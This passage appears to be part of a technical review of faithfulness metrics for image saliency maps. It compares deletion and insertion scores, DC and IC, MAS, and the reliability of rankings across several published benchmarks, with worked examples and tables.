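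Hesse and colleagues had much less trouble with baselines. Their ranking with a zero baseline had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the ranking for random values and 0.96 with the one for a blurred image. They fine-tuned a separate network for each baseline, so each network had learned that its own kind of blank patch carried no information. This suggests that some of the instability elsewhere comes from unfamiliar images. But they compared only three baselines, and they blanked out only one patch at a time. (MAS also reacted less to a new baseline than the areas did, but partly because one of its two curves doesn't use the network.)

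### Four ways to mask a breast scan

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* compared four masking methods on a vision transformer that classified breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant, using 116 test scans. Three of the methods replaced the chosen patches with black, white or the lowest intensity in the scan. Black and white lay outside the range of any real scan in the test set. The fourth method, attention masking, blocks the chosen patches inside the transformer instead of replacing them, so the rest of the computation never receives them.

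These are some of the areas under the deletion curve, where lower is better:

| Order of masking | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, saliency maps scored almost the same as a random order, and HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, did slightly worse than random. With attention masking, HiResCAM beat the random order by almost 0.1. The black patches probably disrupted the network so much that their position hardly mattered.

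The paper has only weak evidence for another finding it stresses, that the leading method changed with the replacement. Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout, which combines attention weights with gradients, never differed by more than 0.010, and their confidence intervals always overlapped. The network was also weak, with an accuracy of 57%.

The paper gives two reasons for preferring attention masking: it removes a patch completely, and it separates the methods more clearly. The first reason is stronger, because a test can separate methods clearly and still rank them wrongly. Attention masking works only for transformers, and a network trained on complete scans may still behave oddly when patches are missing.

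### Logits, probabilities and confidence

Earlier examples showed that switching from logits to probabilities changes the proportions between effects. The size of the change depends on the network's confidence. In a version of the four-region example where the effects add up in the logit, A to D contribute 2.0, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4, and the only other class has a logit of 0. A second network is identical except that all its logits are half as large, so it makes the same decisions with less confidence.

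| Regions masked | None | A | A, B | A, B, C | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network, logit | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| First network, probability | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Second network, logit | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Second network, probability | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

In the first network, A contributes five times as much to the logit as D, but masking A lowers the probability by only 0.10, the same amount as masking D later. The proportional map has a DC of 1.00 with logits and −0.21 with probabilities.

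In the second network, the same map has a DC of 0.97 when computed with probabilities. Its regions have the same relative influence as in the first network, and only the confidence has changed. A difference in DC between two networks can therefore reflect a difference in their confidence.

The areas have the same problem. Without rescaling, the deletion AUC is 0.74 for the first network and 0.65 for the second, so the second network's map appears better although the two maps are identical. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025) warn that curves from different models are not directly comparable if the models' predicted probabilities are calibrated differently. They rescale each model's average curve by its own minimum and maximum before taking the area.

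Rescaling corrects for curves that start or end at different heights, but not for curves that bend differently in between. In the example, it gives 0.49 and 0.39, a slightly wider gap than before. Using logits divided by the largest logit gives 0.34 for both networks.

Böhle and colleagues instead test only the 250 images that the model classifies correctly with the most confidence. Hesse and colleagues object that such images may not be typical. In their own test, multiplying all the logits by a positive number doesn't change the ranks, so this kind of difference in confidence doesn't affect the score. It doesn't affect DC and IC either, if both use logits.

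Logits still change when masking shifts every class's logit by the same amount. Such shifts cancel out in the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which also don't flatten near a probability of 1 as p does. With two classes, the log-odds equal the difference between the two logits, so the effects in the example still add up. With more than two classes, the effects on the log-odds generally don't add up exactly, even if the effects on every logit do.

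The map and the effects should also use the same scale. Hesse and colleagues found that computing maps from probabilities instead of logits lowered the scores of nearly all methods on ResNet-50 and VGG-16, and concluded that logits are preferable. But their test measures the effects in logits, which gives maps computed from logits an advantage.

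## What the measures show when they are applied to the same maps

In 2022, Gomez and colleagues introduced deletion correlation (DC), insertion correlation (IC) and sparsity. They computed these three measures and the deletion and insertion AUCs for eleven kinds of saliency map, using photographs from the bird dataset CUB-200-2011. The first six rows below are for maps that explain the same ResNet50. One of them, the activation map (AM), averages the last layer's feature maps, regardless of which class the network chose. The last five rows are for maps from networks with built-in attention, including Interpretability By Parts (IBP), which learns prototypes of object parts.

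| Map | DC | IC | Sparsity | DAUC | IAUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.57 | −0.11 | 6.63 | 0.0279 | 0.18 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.36 | −0.04 | 8.54 | 0.0215 | 0.26 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.35 | −0.07 | 6.73 | 0.0161 | 0.21 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.35 | −0.12 | 5.28 | 0.0286 | 0.16 |
| Score-CAM | 0.32 | −0.05 | 5.96 | 0.0207 | 0.27 |
| AM | 0.31 | −0.09 | 4.04 | 0.0362 | 0.22 |
| BR-NPA | 0.41 | −0.02 | 16.02 | 0.0155 | 0.49 |
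| B-CNN | 0.27 | −0.02 | 12.74 | 0.0208 | 0.30 |
| IBP | 0.23 | −0.04 | 6.56 | 0.0811 | 0.48 |
| ProtoTree | 0.17 | 0.04 | 13.75 | 0.2122 | 0.43 |
| ProtoPNet | 0.10 | −0.06 | 2.18 | 0.2964 | 0.37 |

DC ranged from 0.10 to 0.57 and IC from −0.12 to 0.04. Gomez and colleagues concluded from the IC scores that most maps reflect the regions' effects no better than random values would. They didn't blame the methods, since none had been designed to be calibrated.

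DAUC and DC agree mainly on which maps are worst. ProtoPNet scores worst on both, followed by ProtoTree and IBP. RISE has by far the best DC but only the sixth-best DAUC. The rank correlation between the two measures is 0.69 across all eleven rows, but only 0.18 without the three prototype models.

Those three models may also be at a disadvantage because they produce several maps per image and Gomez and colleagues used only the first. Evidence marked by the other maps can therefore stay visible until late in the deletion. Their areas come from different networks, so they are hard to compare with the ResNet50 rows.

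AM's maps don't depend on the class, but its DC of 0.31 is typical here and almost the same as Score-CAM's 0.32. Sparsity is also only weakly correlated with DC (the rank correlation is 0.30).

### Why IC was below zero on the birds

Ten of the eleven IC values are negative, which would be odd if they were just noise around zero. The areas suggest that this happens because the class score for the ResNet50 maps collapsed almost as soon as masking began in deletion and recovered mostly late in insertion. The score averaged only 2 to 4% of its maximum during deletion and 16 to 27% during insertion.

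Both correlations are computed in order of decreasing saliency, so early score changes raise the correlation and late ones lower it. If a network's score collapses when the first squares are blacked out, and recovers only once most of the blurred image is sharp again, DC will tend to be positive and IC low or negative, even for a sensible map.

If that's right, the maps with the latest recovery should have the lowest IC, and this nearly holds for the six ResNet50 maps. Grad-CAM has the lowest IAUC and the lowest IC, RISE is second-lowest on both, and the rank correlation across the six is 0.89. Six maps is a small sample, but IC seems to have added little to what IAUC already measured on this network.

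### The same measures on embryos

Later in 2022, Gomez and colleagues compared nine approaches on the task of sorting fertility clinics' time-lapse images of embryos, taken over their first days, into 16 stages of development. The data came from 704 videos, and the team computed the metrics on 100 randomly chosen test images. Five approaches explained an ordinary ResNet-50. The other four were attention models, including the Attention Branch Network (ABN), which also trains its attention module to classify the image. All the networks had an accuracy between 70% and 71.3%, so differences in accuracy can't explain the differences between the maps.

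The study also used three metrics that darken the image once instead of step by step. Each multiplies the image by the saliency map, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, or by the inverse of that map:

- Average drop (AD) is the relative fall in the class score when only the salient parts stay bright. A fall from 0.80 to 0.60 gives 0.25, and lower is better.
- Increase in confidence (IIC) is the share of images whose score rises under the same treatment. Higher is better.
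- Average drop in deletion (ADD) is the relative fall when the salient parts go dark instead. Higher is better.

| Map | DAUC | IAUC | DC | IC | AD | ADD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM | 0.134 | 0.308 | −0.174 | 0.075 | 0.397 | 0.325 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.116 | 0.333 | −0.101 | 0.032 | 0.140 | 0.383 |
| RISE | 0.113 | 0.457 | −0.221 | −0.077 | 0.137 | 0.436 |
| Score-CAM | 0.108 | 0.315 | −0.123 | 0.081 | 0.108 | 0.362 |
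| Ablation-CAM | 0.095 | 0.329 | 0.272 | −0.071 | 0.111 | 0.328 |
| ABN | 0.146 | 0.249 | −0.186 | 0.136 | 0.591 | 0.475 |
| IBP | 0.088 | 0.115 | 0.196 | −0.255 | 0.901 | 0.879 |
| B-CNN | 0.077 | 0.221 | −0.208 | 0.124 | 0.491 | 0.482 |
| BR-NPA | 0.071 | 0.261 | 0.185 | −0.146 | 0.910 | 0.887 |

RISE had the highest DC on the birds and has the lowest here, although its insertion AUC is the best of the nine. So RISE's calibration also depends on the network and the images.

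DC and IC have opposite signs for eight of the nine approaches. Interactions between image regions could explain this. For example, a map that marks only one of two sheep has a negative DC and a positive IC if either sheep is enough for the network to predict the class, and the reverse if it needs both.

Gomez and colleagues did not test this explanation, and two results suggest it is incomplete. First, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM explain the same network on the same images, yet Score-CAM has a negative DC and a positive IC, while Ablation-CAM has the reverse, so the maps must matter as well as the interactions. Second, a network with more evidence than it needs should keep a high score while the first regions are removed, but the deletion AUCs show that the score was low for most of the procedure, including for the six approaches with a negative DC.

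An early collapse in the score would normally make DC positive, as it did on the bird images. One possible explanation is the printed formula for DC, which leaves out the drop from the first masking. If the code does the same, the largest drop could be missing, and the correlation among the remaining changes could have either sign. The score may also have risen again after its first fall. Publishing a few individual deletion curves would probably show the cause.

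### Masking salient areas or revealing them

To see which metrics agree, Gomez and colleagues used Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. With P for the number of pairs that both metrics put in the same order and Q for the number they put in opposite orders, and no ties,

τ = (P − Q) / (P + Q).

Nine approaches form 36 pairs. DC and IC rank 10 pairs in the same order and 26 in opposite orders, so Kendall's τ is −16/36, or −0.44. AD and ADD disagree even more, with a τ of −0.61, although both are supposed to measure faithfulness.

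They then compared the metrics image by image. For each image, they treated a metric's scores for the nine approaches as one point, measured the distance between points with Kendall's tau, and plotted the points in two dimensions with t-SNE. They left out IIC because it can only be 0 or 1 on a single image. The points formed two groups, one for the metrics that mask the salient areas (DAUC, DC and ADD) and one for those that reveal them (IAUC, IC and AD).

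By average rank, the attention models BR-NPA and IBP come first under the masking metrics and last under the revealing metrics (with IIC added back), where Score-CAM comes first. Gomez and colleagues concluded that masking metrics favour attention models, while revealing metrics favour methods that explain an existing network.

The grouping makes sense, because masking tests whether the marked area is necessary for the score and revealing tests whether it is sufficient. But measures in the same group don't always agree. On the averages in the table, IAUC and IC have a tau of −0.11, although both reveal the image in the same order.

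The link with attention models looks weaker still, because the bird benchmark contradicts it. On the embryos, all four attention models have a lower insertion AUC than every other approach, but on the birds all five have a higher insertion AUC than all six ResNet50 maps. DC, a masking metric, should favour attention models, yet four of the five score lower on it than every ResNet50 map on the birds.

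The size of the highlighted area may explain part of the embryo result. Multiplying an image by a map with a sparsity of 16, as BR-NPA's had on the birds, leaves the average pixel with 1/16 of its brightness. AM's sparsity of 4 leaves a quarter. AD therefore penalises narrow maps heavily, whatever they mark. On the embryos, BR-NPA highlighted small structures such as the two nuclei visible just after fertilisation, while Score-CAM highlighted the whole embryo.

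Those small structures are biologically relevant, but Gomez and colleagues didn't conclude that BR-NPA's network uses better evidence. BR-NPA's maps have 56 by 56 cells and Score-CAM's have only 14 by 14, so Score-CAM couldn't have shown such detail even if the network relied on it.

### FRInGe: better on MAS than on the areas

Both benchmarks are from 2022 and cover only convolutional networks. Measures also disagreed in 2026, when Martino and Tschiatschek scored their method FRInGe with Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS), the AUCs and infidelity.

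FRInGe is a form of integrated gradients that doesn't require choosing a baseline image. It changes the photograph in small steps that move the network's prediction towards equal probabilities for all 1,000 classes. The steps are meant to follow the shortest path from the original prediction to the uniform one under the Fisher–Rao metric, a standard measure of distance between probability distributions. Each pixel's value in the saliency map is the sum, over all steps, of the class logit's gradient at that pixel multiplied by the change in the pixel.

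Martino and Tschiatschek used about 1,000 ImageNet photographs and six networks, and compared FRInGe with ten other methods. Its closest rival was usually BlurIG, which integrates gradients while blurring the image. Each cell gives FRInGe's score and then BlurIG's:

| Network | MAS insertion | MAS deletion | Insertion AUC | Deletion AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.597 / 0.577 | 0.264 / 0.276 | 0.492 / 0.563 | 0.130 / 0.096 |
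| ResNet-50 | 0.648 / 0.619 | 0.302 / 0.303 | 0.581 / 0.621 | 0.161 / 0.128 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.679 / 0.662 | 0.351 / 0.338 | 0.641 / 0.694 | 0.228 / 0.166 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.691 / 0.666 | 0.392 / 0.379 | 0.681 / 0.704 | 0.265 / 0.206 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.761 / 0.735 | 0.444 / 0.386 | 0.709 / 0.758 | 0.240 / 0.174 |
| VGG-19 | 0.588 / 0.596 | 0.255 / 0.266 | 0.503 / 0.567 | 0.119 / 0.098 |

FRInGe had the best MAS insertion score on five of the six networks and the best MAS deletion score on three. BlurIG had the best insertion and deletion AUCs on all six, possibly because the tests also replaced pixels with blur, as Martino and Tschiatschek point out.

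The AUCs and MAS scores are computed from different curves. The AUCs replace pixels with an average over a window about a tenth of the image wide, while MAS uses a separate Gaussian blur. This is why FRInGe can have a higher MAS insertion score than insertion AUC on ResNet-18 (0.597 against 0.492), which would be impossible on a shared curve because MAS only subtracts a penalty. Some of the change in ranking between AUC and MAS may therefore come from the blur, rather than from one method having good proportions and another a good order. The area under the MAS curve before the penalty would show how much.

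The tuning is less of a worry because Martino and Tschiatschek chose FRInGe's settings to improve the AUCs and infidelity, not MAS. However, they tuned on some of the images they later used for the comparison.

FRInGe's gain seems to come more from smoothing than from the Fisher–Rao geometry. The method penalises speckle in both the changing image and the steps that change it. With these penalties, its MAS insertion score on ResNet-18 was 0.597. Without them it was 0.399, slightly below the 0.414 of a version with neither the penalties nor the geometry. Each version was tuned separately, so this isn't a clean comparison. Concentration alone doesn't explain the gain, because IG², another variant of integrated gradients, produced more concentrated maps by the Gini index but scored 0.421.

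Infidelity hardly separated the leading methods. On ResNet-18, five of the eleven scored 0.057 or 0.058, while GeoIG scored 3,810, even though its deletion AUC was almost as good as FRInGe's. Martino and Tschiatschek used infidelity without rescaling, so a map in the wrong units gets a very large error. A map with tiny values predicts almost no change, so its infidelity is roughly the average squared change in the logit, however it ranks the pixels. The five nearly identical scores appear to be close to that value, and it would be useful to score a blank map for comparison.

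### Rankings that change from image to image

The scores so far are averages over many images, but a doctor looking at one scan needs to know whether a metric can pick the better map for that scan. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2020) tested this with Krippendorff's alpha, the measure of agreement that Walker and colleagues later applied to MAS.

The experiment used a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, and all 10,000 test images. It compared four saliency methods and an edge detector, which does not use the network. Two of the metrics were deletion scores, one removing the most salient pixels first and the other the least salient. The third, the faithfulness estimate, correlates saliency values with the effects of replacing single pixels. It was calculated from 100 randomly chosen pixels because testing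 every pixel would have taken too long. Each metric was calculated twice, once replacing pixels with the dataset average and once with random colours.

| Metric | Average colour, with edge detector | Random colours, with edge detector | Average colour, without edge detector | Random colours, without edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness estimate | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Most salient first, 20 pixels | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
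| Most salient first, 100 pixels | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Least salient first, 100 pixels | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |

Researchers often treat an alpha below 0.65 as unreliable, and the best value here is 0.48. Even that value is inflated by the edge detector, which is easy to rank because it usually comes last. Removing more pixels consistently raised alpha.

Alpha may be low because the metric is noisy or because different methods are best for different images. Tomsett and colleagues found that scores varied with the class of the image, with better faithfulness estimates for frogs than for other classes, which suggests that at least some of the variation is real.

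A low alpha also says more about single images than about averages. If the errors on different images are independent, the Spearman–Brown formula from psychological testing gives the approximate reliability of an average over n images:

n·α / (1 + (n − 1)·α).

Averaged over 100 images, the reliability is 0.96 with an alpha of 0.18 and 0.81 with an alpha of 0.04. So a metric can be nearly useless for choosing a map for one scan and still rank methods quite stably over a dataset, though the stable ranking may not be correct.

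*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* shows that the ranking of saliency methods can change with the order in which pixels are removed. Removing the most salient pixels first put gradient × input or SHAP at the top, depending on the replacement colour. Removing the least salient first put an edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation, at the top, and gradient × input last.

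Tomsett and colleagues suggest two causes. Edge-like maps give low values to large patches of uniform colour, and painting over those patches has little effect on the network's output. SHAP and gradient × input also produce negative values, so the "least salient first" order begins with pixels that supposedly count against the class. On the roughly 1,600 images where the network was less confident, these methods did better than a random order under that test.

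They caution that the general reliability of such metrics can't be established from one small network, and they advise running the same checks on one's own model and data. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) considers the same statistic but proposes changing how the network is trained to make the rankings more consistent.

### Consistent scores from mosaics

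A test that masks nothing can be much more consistent. In *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) arranged four photographs in a two-by-two mosaic, two from the class being explained and two from other classes. They assumed that evidence for a class lies in the photographs of that class. Their main metric, precision, is the share of positive saliency that falls on those two photographs.

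Fresz and colleagues compared eight methods on three sets of mosaics. One set paired tabby cats with sports cars, another paired two similar breeds of mountain dog, and the largest had 10,000 mosaics from all the ImageNet classes. On ResNet50, alpha for precision was 0.88 for cats and cars and 0.71 for ImageNet. On VGG11, a smaller network, alpha for precision stayed below 0.6. They could calculate further metrics for the four methods that also produce negative values, and the alphas on ImageNet ranged from 0.49 to 0.85.

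These values don't show that mosaics are a better test than deletion, because the methods, networks and images all differ from those of Tomsett and colleagues. Consistency is also easier to achieve than correctness. Fresz and colleagues note that a map with a single bright pixel in the right photograph would get a perfect score.

A map with the wrong proportions can even score higher on precision. Suppose the four regions of the running example are the four photographs of a mosaic, with A and B from the class being explained. The network takes 75% of its score from those two, and the proportional map correctly gives them 75% of the saliency. The peaked map gives them 95%, so its precision is higher. When a network draws some evidence from the other photographs, the best-calibrated map is not the one with the highest precision, and greater consistency does not change that.

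### Comparing a map with its reverse

Scores vary between images partly because of the images themselves, so a deletion AUC of 0.30 may be excellent for one photograph and poor for another. A common remedy is to subtract the score of a random map, but one random map may happen to be good or bad. In *Evaluate with the Inverse*, Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne (2025) instead subtract the score of the reversed map, which ranks the regions in the opposite order, and call the difference the quality gap estimate.

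In the four-region example, the correct order has a gap of 0.325 on insertion AUC. In the photograph where either of two sheep is enough, the gap is zero, so the insertion AUC of 0.75 is not evidence in favour of the map.

When deletion and insertion use the same baseline, the gap equals insertion AUC minus deletion AUC, the single score that *Poly-CAM* had already proposed. The general definition also works with other metrics.

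Eiras-Franco and colleagues checked how well the gap preserves the original metric's ranking of maps. On two small tabular datasets, with 10 and 9 features, they could test every possible ordering of the features, which for 10 features means 3,628,800 maps per input. With 10 features, the gap put 85% of pairs in the same order as the original metric, a tau of 0.70. To match that using random maps, they had to average over more than six of them, which took several times as much computation.

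The results on larger data were mixed. With patches of ImageNet photographs, using the gap instead of subtracting one random map raised tau by 0.11 to 0.15, but with single pixels the increase was only 0.02 to 0.04. The agreement measure rose by 0.37 to 0.40 for the faithfulness estimate, but by less than 0.01 for the faithfulness correlation.

Eiras-Franco and colleagues attribute the last result to instability. The faithfulness correlation masks random groups of features, so it can give the same map quite different scores on different runs, and subtracting another unstable score doesn't remove that instability.

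A direct measure of reliability, scored from 0 to 1, is higher when a metric stays steady under small disturbances to the input or the network and reacts to severe ones. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, the deletion-style metric's reliability score rose from 0.579 with a random map to 0.801 with the reversed map. The scores for two metrics that measure whether the saliency falls on the right object changed by at most 0.002.

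### Telling noise from a real difference

Gevaert and colleagues measure how well the metrics agree with each other separately from how consistent each one is across images. A noisy metric can't correlate strongly with anything, including a second run of itself, so a low correlation between two metrics is evidence that they measure different properties only if each is reasonably consistent on its own.

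More data also helps to separate the causes, because averaging reduces noise but preserves real differences. Tomsett and colleagues had 10,000 images and very narrow confidence intervals around their averages, and the ranking still reversed when they removed the least salient pixels first, so sampling noise can't explain the reversal. Noise is also unlikely to explain BR-NPA's scores on the embryos, where it was worst on AD and best on ADD, in both cases far from most of the other approaches.

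The faithfulness correlation is the clearest case of noise because it uses random groups. Running it twice on the same map shows how noisy it is. Tomsett and colleagues left out repeat tests because their saliency methods and network were deterministic, but repeating the versions that used random colours would still have been informative.

The reliability of DC and IC is harder to judge because, with a black or blurred baseline, they involve no random draws and a second run gives the same number. Neither benchmark by Gomez and colleagues has confidence intervals, and a difference such as −0.101 against −0.123 on 100 embryo images could easily be chance. The close match between IC and insertion AUC on the birds suggests that IC wasn't pure noise there. A simple check would be to split the test images into two halves, rank the methods by DC in each half, and see whether the rankings agree.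 If they don't, the disagreement between DC and the other measures is weak evidence about calibration.
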